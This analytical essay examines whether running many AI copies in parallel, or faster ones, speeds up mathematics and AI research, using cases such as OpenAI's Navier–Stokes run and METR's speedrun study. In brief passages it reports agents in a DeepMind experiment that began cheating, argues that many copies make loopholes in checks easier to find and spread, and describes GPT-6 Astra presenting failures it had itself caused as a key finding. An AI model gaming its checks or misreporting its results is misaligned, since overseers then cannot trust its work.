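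The time a model takes to finish the same task equally well is a better measure of speed than tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* includes minutes per task, calculated from a model's speed and the number of tokens it uses. GPT-6 Luna on its low-effort setting is the quickest, at 0.6 minutes per task, but it is far from the most capable. Some forecasts assume AI systems that do research at 30 times human speed, and tokens per second alone is not enough to determine whether a model works that fast.

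### What faster writing does not shorten

Cerebras also timed whole tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode completed a sample of professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times as fast as the standard version, and hard exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If its writing really was 14 times as fast throughout, the formula for waiting time implies that about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks went to other things, such as running tools. Even infinitely fast writing could then speed them up by a factor of only about 8.7. (These are the vendor's own tests, and the average increase in writing speed may have been less than 14-fold.)

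In many kinds of work, the share of waiting is much larger. Here are some invented but plausible cases:

| Task | Writing | Waiting | Total with writing 14 times as fast | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 30 minutes | 10 minutes of tests | 12 minutes | 3.3 |
| Trying a new training method | 2 days | 5 days of training | 5.1 days | 1.4 |
| Testing a drug on cells | 2 days | 28 days of cell growth | 28.1 days | 1.07 |

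More processors could shorten the tests and perhaps the training run, but not the growth of the cells.

OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. It expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in one working day. This is possible only if the experiments themselves take minutes or hours and most of the delay comes from planning them and analysing the results.

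### How much faster a large model could get

Buyers can already get a leading model at 2.5 times its standard speed, or at 8 to 14 times in the fastest modes. Much higher speeds require new hardware. Ma and Patterson show that the bandwidth of one stack of the memory that AI chips use rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, doubling about every three years. They suggest stacking processors directly on memory and building networks with shorter delays, but both still need research. With such memory or wafer-scale chips, Davies and colleagues expect 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for large models with long contexts, roughly 30 to 50 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol (about 54 tokens per second).

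They conclude that 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or ways of generating more tokens in parallel. Of these, only shorter contexts and better speculative decoding could speed up a fixed model, because switching to a smaller model or a diffusion model would replace it.

A copy sped up a thousandfold, like the one that spent an hour on a proof, would generate about 54,000 tokens per second, or one every 18 microseconds. With 60 layers and three exchanges between chips per layer, each exchange could take at most 0.1 microseconds, even if reading the weights took no time. Davies and colleagues assume that an exchange takes twice that long in groups of fewer than 16 chips.

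## Runs of hundreds or thousands of copies on mathematics and science

A company with enough hardware can run ten thousand copies of a leading model, although nobody can yet run one a thousand times faster. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran that many copies in September 2026, and how they settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics within four days.

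### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official description lists four versions of the problem, A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that a singularity can form.

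OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few others. The run went like this:

1. The researchers divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Agents could send messages within their group, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet.
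2. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A and B and others on C and D.
3. Some agents worked on easier problems. One of these was whether a singularity can form under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents proved that it can, after about 50 hours.
4. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
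5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and put these into new prompts for the others.
6. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group that had received such prompts proved versions C and D. It had about 10,000 agents working at once.
7. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then translated the proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours.

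People therefore chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one of them, and arranged the exchange between groups. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone contributing a mathematical argument during the run.

### A hundred years of work

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. Spread over 88 hours, that gives

$$\frac{13{,}000{,}000\text{ tokens}}{88 \times 3{,}600\text{ seconds}} \approx 41\text{ tokens per second}$$

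for each agent, an ordinary speed for a leading model. One agent doing all this work in turn at the same speed would need 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. To finish in 88 hours, it would have to write about 410,000 tokens per second, more than 500 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol writes on Cerebras's chips.

These averages are rough, because the group probably did not have 10,000 agents from the start. If the Euler group began with the first agents, it reached its solution around hour 50, and OpenAI moved agents over from other problems only after that. If all the writing on Navier–Stokes happened in the last 38 hours, each agent would have written 95 tokens per second, and one agent would need 43 years to write the same amount at that speed.

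The hundred years measure the total work rather than its depth, including approaches that led nowhere and probably many arguments that several agents found independently. The run only sets an upper limit on depth, because no chain of dependent steps in it can have lasted longer than 88 hours, or about 13 million tokens at the average speed, even if the chain passed from agent to agent. The shortest chain that could have led to the proof may be far shorter. A copy that already knew the argument could write out OpenAI's proof for the Euler equations, which has nearly 60 pages, in about an hour.

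The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, about 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes. Agents wrote an average of 48,000 tokens per message sent, so messages were probably a small part of their output. But if messages averaged 500 tokens, an agent that read them all would have read 1.35 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as it wrote. With this many copies, someone or something has to select what the others need to know, and here Codex did part of the selecting.

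Adding more agents also could not have shortened the whole project without limit. The translation into Lean took 16% of the 105 hours, and it could not start in earnest until there was a proof to translate.

### An endless chain with a short proof

Much of the mathematics behind the result is older than the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two build a singularity from infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023 they had proved that a singularity can form under the Euler equations if an outside force pushes the fluid, but combining the layers made that force too irregular to satisfy the rules of the Millennium problem. The remaining task was to find layers that could be combined with a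 smooth force.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* builds a related cascade with no outside force. Each stage starts from a smooth flow, the parent, and adds a small, rapidly varying wave near the centre. The parent's motion stretches and amplifies this wave. Together they form a new smooth flow, which becomes the parent in the next stage. The velocity changes more steeply at the centre with each stage, and the times at which this happens approach a finite limit. The changes to the starting flow shrink so fast that it remains smooth.

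There are infinitely many stages, and each depends on the one before, but nobody has to work through them in order. The proof shows once that a suitable parent always produces a suitable child, and the rest follows by induction. As with the shortcut for Rule 90, a mathematical insight replaces a long chain of steps with a short one.

The proof also splits into parts that fit together in a known way. One part assumes that the wave grows in a certain way and turns it into an exact solution of the equations, and another proves that the wave does grow that way. Once such a plan exists, two groups of copies can work on the two parts at the same time, whether or not OpenAI's agents did, but the work of finding the plan is harder to divide.

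### Numbers or a better model

Running many copies clearly saved time, because no available speed-up would have let one copy do so much work in a week. OpenAI also gave its groups different versions and encouraged different approaches, which makes copies less alike than random draws from the same prompt.

But the run does not show that it took 10,000 copies to find the proof. OpenAI launched the run because the new model had done much better than earlier ones on the company's tests. The researchers also moved the agents to a further trained version when it became available during the run, so the model was not fixed. There is no known control run with 10,000 copies of an older model or 100 copies of the new one.

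Without a control, OpenAI's figures are compatible with either a large or a small benefit from using 10,000 agents instead of 100. Suppose the decisive idea occurs once in every 300,000 hours of agent time. Then 10,000 agents can expect it after 30 hours, and 100 agents after four months. If it occurs once in every 3,000 hours, 100 agents can expect it after 30 hours, and adding another 9,900 saves little more than a day.

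The Euler run, with a hundred copies of the new model, is the closest thing to a comparison at smaller scale. It used about 5,000 hours of agent time, less than a hundredth of the estimated 880,000 hours for Navier–Stokes, and produced a major result, though on a problem that OpenAI considered easier.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reached a similar point by working very differently. According to Willison (2026), they worked on these problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. A week later they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They also started from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but OpenAI says that its own proof differs significantly from theirs, and OpenAI's proof establishes a different statement, without a force.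 Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November the two announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. This is not a control either, because two experts spent much more time on the problem and by November could read OpenAI's proof.

The pair had entered drafts of their work into Codex, and Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI trained its model on them. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. The company considers it unlikely but possible that anonymised records of the pair's sessions contributed to training its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the approaches appear to be different.

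Costs are better evidence of how often large numbers of copies are necessary. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates the computing cost of solving Navier–Stokes at $2.7 million, in line with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned. The average for nine other open problems that AI had recently solved was $110. At the same cost per token, $110 pays for about five million tokens, less than half of what one of the 10,000 agents wrote.

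These estimates are very uncertain because companies publish little about their computing. But they differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so most of the gap would remain even if the errors were large. It seems that better models made many problems solvable with little computation, and that very large runs solved a few harder ones. This fits with a Quanta article, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which reported that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. However, one prompt can start many agents, so this does not prove that each result came from one copy.

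### The Riemann hypothesis

Other large projects differ in how much they reveal about their size and in how anyone could check the result:

| Project | Copies | Time | Check | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations without a force (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Written proof | Chose the problem |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Lean | Assigned versions, moved agents, arranged exchange |
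| Riemann hypothesis, failed attempt (Anthropic) | A coordinator and subagents | 54 hours | Lean, for a by-product | One person in conversation with the coordinator |
| Riemann hypothesis, proof (Alpöge and Claude) | Undisclosed | About six weeks from the first key result | Lean and several other checkers | Expert gave ideas and direction |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (Physical Superintelligence) | A research system using one model | Proof on the third day | Lean and human experts | Experts studied the finished proof |
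| DNA search (Anthropic) | About 950 | 21 hours | No formal check | Disputed |

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about how regularly prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, one person and a copy of Claude acting as coordinator spent 54 hours on it in a single conversation. Anthropic's published record shows that the coordinator sent subagents written briefs, each with a target and a list of earlier reports to read first, and did almost no mathematics itself.

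Each brief also required a control case, usually a related function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. If an argument would prove the hypothesis for that function too, it must contain a mistake. This test takes little work, and a subagent can apply it to an unfinished idea, long before there is a complete proof for Lean to check. The attempt failed to prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it led to a smaller new result, which a member of staff and Claude then formalized in Lean.

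OpenAI's agents did not solve the Riemann Hypothesis in September either, although it was among the Millennium problems they tried. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then contributed more and more, and near the end "far outpaced" Alpöge. The accompanying timeline runs from an OpenAI result of 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

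Several things had changed since August: an expert now directed the work, it lasted weeks instead of days, and other results had appeared that suggested how to proceed. Claude may also have improved. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof, but notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much was used. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much the number of copies contributed.

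One intermediate result among OpenAI's 377, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, suggests how running many copies could help. This hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had long expected that proving it would require new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof instead connects known ideas in a surprising way. Copies can divide a search for such connections among themselves. A list of 1,000 known techniques contains about 500,000 pairs, or 50 for each of 10,000 copies, and about 166 million triples, or 16,600 per copy. Combinations of five or six are so numerous that the copies would need good judgement about which ones to ignore.

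### Checking a proof and understanding it

Volunteers took only about a day to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although it is 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines. Two programs confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check that covered all 175,187 files.

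Understanding it is much slower. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has used several AI models to draft a readable guide. Two days after the announcement, the guide had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright. When thousands of copies produce mathematics, a program can check the results as fast as they appear, but people may take years to learn the ideas and build on them.

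Getting a proof into a form that Lean can check may also take longer than finding it. Binder estimates that formalizing a result costs an average of $940 in computing, more than eight times the average for solving a problem in a different, larger set. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run in which Claude took about eleven days to formalize the theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s. Formalizing a known proof is often easy to divide among copies, because the proof shows in advance which lemmas it needs.

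Human experts quickly understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it in November 2026. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. Lean has certified the proof, and *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), by Aaronson, reports that human experts have also read and understood it. Three days is again an upper limit on depth at that system's speed, but we can infer little from it about how many copies were necessary.

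Running more copies also makes it more likely that one of them will find a flaw in the checks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to solve mathematics problems together. The agents took on different roles, and some began to cheat while others worked against the cheating. If each agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents finds it is 63%. If the agents share messages, the one that finds it can spread it to the rest.

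Sharing works best where a program can reliably score partial results. Agents with a shared forum raised a record in sphere packing, the problem of fitting equal balls together as closely as possible. A program can check an arrangement by calculating the distances between the balls, and any agent can then try to improve on the best one so far. Partial proofs of the Riemann hypothesis can't be scored this way, because it is hard to tell whether half a proof is worth continuing.

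### A search through DNA

Outside mathematics, the copies' findings often can't be confirmed quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. One agent would have needed a little over two years to work the same total hours. Searching a database, like finding an entry in a long list, is close to an ideal task for many copies.

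Even so, by early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding that out takes slow laboratory work.

Whether the discovery was new is also disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

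The answer affects how to interpret the number 950. If the agents had to pick out something remarkable from entire databases, dividing the search saved them a great deal of time, but if somebody had told them which kind of enzyme to look for, a much smaller search might have found it.

### Failures that nobody reports

Companies that announce successes seldom say how many attempts failed. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems had cost as much without being solved. If there were 90, the cost per solution would be up to ten times as high. The method would also have failed on 90% of the problems, although a reader who saw only the ten successes would conclude that it nearly always works.

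OpenAI was unusually open about this in its Navier–Stokes announcement. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and quotes its researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company expected to solve none. OpenAI solved one and used about 300 billion tokens across everything it tried, well over half of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

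However, OpenAI withdrew agents from the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so one success in six is not a fair measure of what 10,000 copies can do. This also biases comparisons between large and small runs. If companies add copies only where a small run has already gone well, large runs will succeed more often than small ones even if the extra copies contribute nothing.

Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. This avoids part of the first bias, because nobody chose the problems for their results. Of the top 300, 95 had been solved in about six months, compared with a long-run rate of about 1% per year. The announced successes are therefore not just a few lucky picks from a huge pool of problems. These figures do not show how many copies worked on each problem, or how many have already tried the other 205 and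 failed.

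## Measured returns from more agents in AI research

If one of ten thousand copies finds a proof, a program like Lean can confirm it, but research on AI has no such check. Researchers typically want to know whether a change to a training method produces a better model. They find out by running experiments, which cost money, take time and give slightly different results when repeated. Often they don't know which question to ask.

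Random variation becomes a bigger problem as the number of copies grows. Suppose agents try 650 changes to a training program, none of which makes a difference, and the measured training time varies by about 0.3% from run to run. The best of the 650 will then look about 0.9% faster by luck. If a hundred times as many agents try 65,000 useless changes, the best will look about 1.3% faster. Timing each change eight times and taking the average reduces these false gains to about 0.3% and 0.5%, but requires eight times as many runs.

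Agents must also wait for experiments to finish. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. At that length, a company could run only three or four of them in sequence each year, however many agents studied the results.

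### When people become better value than agents

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a measurement of agents' returns in July 2026. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. The definition assumes that returns diminish faster for agents than for people. Otherwise, an agent that was better value at the start might remain so at every budget and have no horizon.

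METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes. Two of the most prolific contributors told METR they had spent a total of 142 hours on six of their records, for improvements that added up to 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and corrected for its tendency to underestimate. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

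METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of March 2026. Each could use 32 chips and spend about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. METR afterwards repeated the agents' apparent improvements more than 40 times to see which were real. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had only followed noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300:

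| Model | Confirmed improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%. Opus 4.8 reached 1.3% after spending $3,300, and tripling that to about $10,000 added only about 0.2 percentage points.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. By contrast, the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck. METR thinks the agents ran many wasteful experiments because they had constant access to so many chips. A better set-up would probably achieve the same improvements for less money, but METR doubts it would make them much larger.

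In earlier versions with eight chips, the agents waited longer between experiments. METR's informal impression is that moving to 32 chips let them use their tokens about twice as fast.

The agents mostly adjusted existing settings. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 versions of the program, many of them small variations on one another. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas behind the two best results, but the acceptable ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes, such as freezing part of the network when the target was almost reached, were tuned so closely to the target that they would be of little use elsewhere. GPT-5.5 produced the maintainer's favourite, which saved about 0.4%, by measuring how long each training step took and then rewriting the code that supplies the chips with data.

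The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The improvements of 1% and 1.5% are more reliable because they don't depend on anybody's wages. They equal one or two typical human contributions to the speedrun at this stage. But they come from one run per model on one problem, without human help, and from a starting point that already included some work by agents. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do much better.

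### Why a second run does not double the gain

An agent that can match several thousand dollars of human work won't match twice as much if a company runs it twice. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person picks slowly at every height. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, and neither can a second robot of the same height.

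Let λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. Let x<sub>A</sub> and x<sub>H</sub> be the amounts spent on agents and people, and r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>H</sub> the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples still on the tree is then

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

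Suppose there are 100 possible improvements of equal value, and 20 are within the agent's reach. Each $1,000 of agent work finds half of those 20 that are still left. Each $1,000 of human work finds 2% of everything left, high or low. Starting from an untouched tree, they find:

| Money spent | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| $2,000 | 15 | 4 |
| $5,000 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
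| $11,000 | 20 | 20 |
| $20,000 | 20 | 33 |
| $50,000 | 20 | 64 |

The expenditure horizon here is about $11,000. A first run costing $2,000 finds 15 improvements, and a second finds only 3.75 more. The second run adds the same number whether it follows the first or happens at the same time, because two independent copies would find many of the same improvements.

A company should switch to people well before the horizon. After $3,000 of work, the agent has found 17.5 improvements and 82.5 remain. Another $1,000 would buy 1.25 improvements from the agent or 1.65 from people. People still find 2% of what remains for each $1,000, the same rate as before, so the agent has produced only a single jump in progress. A new model with a longer reach would produce another jump.

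More copies mean more spending on agents, and faster copies get the same work done sooner. Neither changes λ, so both leave 80 improvements unmade. Better tools can raise λ even if the model stays the same, and a better model can also raise it. If the improvements are to AI itself, making the easy ones may help build that better model.

The sharp line between reachable and unreachable apples is a simplification. In METR's runs, each doubling of the money spent on the newer models brought roughly the same further gain, up to several thousand dollars. The likely reason, as with coverage in repeated sampling, is that improvements range from easy to nearly impossible for an agent. If so, more copies always add something, but at a steeply rising price. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the possibility that a human discovery puts new improvements within an agent's reach.

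The model does explain why agents achieve more on programs that no agent has worked on before. In March 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved the program by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of these when he tuned the program by hand. The speedrun's code had already been through dozens of rounds of public competition, which may be why much more expensive runs found far fewer improvements in it.

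People have found some of the improvements that are hard to find. The most famous is Muon, a new method of updating a model's weights, which cut the speedrun's time by 21% in October 2024. Several companies now use it for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Two changes that AI systems contributed to the speedrun saved about 1% each. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because Muon came early, when there was more to gain. Since the beginning of 2025, no single contribution has saved more than 8%.

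### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Much of a researcher's work is hard to measure, unlike training time, so Epoch AI, the research group where Trammell works, tested models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. It graded the results as it would grade an employee's. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

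*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model fully succeeded. In October it had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

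The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A faster copy could easily write ten versions of a report instead of relying on its first attempt, but somebody has to choose among them, and a model that rates its own work above better work is a poor judge. Wu found that just telling a model to continue helps little, but further experiments would give it new information.

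If a model rarely has new ideas, running more copies can make up for this only if it sometimes has them and someone can recognize them. Trammell thinks copies of one model are severely limited by sharing so many biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Whether more copies can help with missed findings depends on the kind of mistake. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy assigned to look for faults in the setup might have caught this, and could have confirmed it by repeating the failed runs with a higher limit. A claim that one valid result matters more than another is harder to check. Copies may all overlook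 the same result, and a vote among them would then confirm the mistake.

### A faster fall in pretraining loss

In contrast to these modest results, there are signs that AI research as a whole has sped up. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of

$$-\ln p$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

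In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. On average, the probability of the right token rose by about 2% per year at the old rate and rises by about 17% per year at the new one.

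The record does not show what caused the drop in loss. The loss might well have fallen like this if thousands of agents had made OpenAI's research more productive, but gw argues that ordinary human research explains most of the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. In gw's view, the company applied two years of accumulated ideas at once and then quickly caught up on scale.

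The change may also be less sharp than it looks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The newsletter expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits having used only a small amount of test data. The earliest models also divided text into tokens differently, and the figures may not correct for that.

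There are two reasons to doubt that agents were the main cause. Cunningham and Shetty expected pretraining to be one of the harder parts of AI research for agents, because learning whether a change works at full scale takes so long and costs so much. And Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki himself expects a burst of discoveries in training methods, with help from AI, as early as 2027, which suggests that most of AI's contribution is still to come. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each model took to train and which improvements came from agents.

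Pretraining loss is also only a partial measure of what research achieves. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve in December and also stresses that the curve leaves out this later stage of training.

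### Varying only the number of agents

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the number of agents. METR measured what a single agent achieved as it spent more money over five days. The agent's returns fell partly because the easiest improvements were gone, which would also have happened to one agent working for longer. The loss record combines the effects of human work, agent work, new ideas and additional chips.

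Trammell, whose growth model a later section covers, proposes an experiment that would separate these effects. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. They could see at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or lose time to coordination. They could also repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether they let larger groups work productively.

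A useful further experiment would compare ten agents working for one day with one agent working for ten days. Both would do the same amount of work, so any lead for the single agent would show how much is lost by dividing the work. This would still not show what a copy running ten times faster could do in one day, because the single agent's experiments would also have ten days to finish.

Larger groups try more changes and so get more measurements that look good by chance. The researchers would therefore have to retest every apparent improvement many times, as METR did. They would also have to decide how many chips each group gets. If a thousand agents shared 32 chips, they would spend most of their time waiting, and the experiment would mainly measure the effect of the chip shortage. If each agent had 32 chips, five days would cost about $10 million at METR's prices. Groups of one, three,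 ten and thirty agents would cost about $440,000 in total.

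## Growth models and thought experiments on the routes to transformative AI

Until somebody runs such an experiment, forecasters have to assume how much progress extra agents would bring. Most build the assumption into an equation that economists developed for human researchers, and some rely on thought experiments about imaginary companies. Nearly all this work concerns AI research, because AI that improves AI could start a feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress would then keep accelerating even without more chips, a scenario forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

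### The research production function

Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research effort. In the form that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses, technology improves at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.25 and technology becomes sixteen times better, the same research effort produces only half the percentage growth it did before.

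The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling them raises the rate by only 62%, and if λ is 0.4, by 32%, because researchers repeat one another's work or wait for one another.

Faster researchers escape this penalty, since they add no colleagues to coordinate with. If nothing else holds up the work, n copies at s times human speed therefore count as

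$$s \times n^{\lambda}$$

ordinary researchers working at full effectiveness. The following three workforces do the same total amount of thinking:

| Workforce | Value if λ = 0.7 | Value if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 117 | 15 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 324 | 117 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 900 |

A company would need about 3,900 copies at human speed to match the thirty fast copies if λ is 0.7, and about 148,000 if λ is 0.4.

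The evidence for any particular exponent is weak. Forethought uses 0.6 in the model described below. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has called 0.4 about the harshest penalty in use and believed that it came from studies of software engineering. Tadepalli shows that one cannot estimate λ on its own from the usual growth data. The number of researchers has grown while ideas have become harder to find, so the data fit equally well whether the penalty is severe and ideas get harder to find slowly, or the penalty is mild and they get harder to find quickly.

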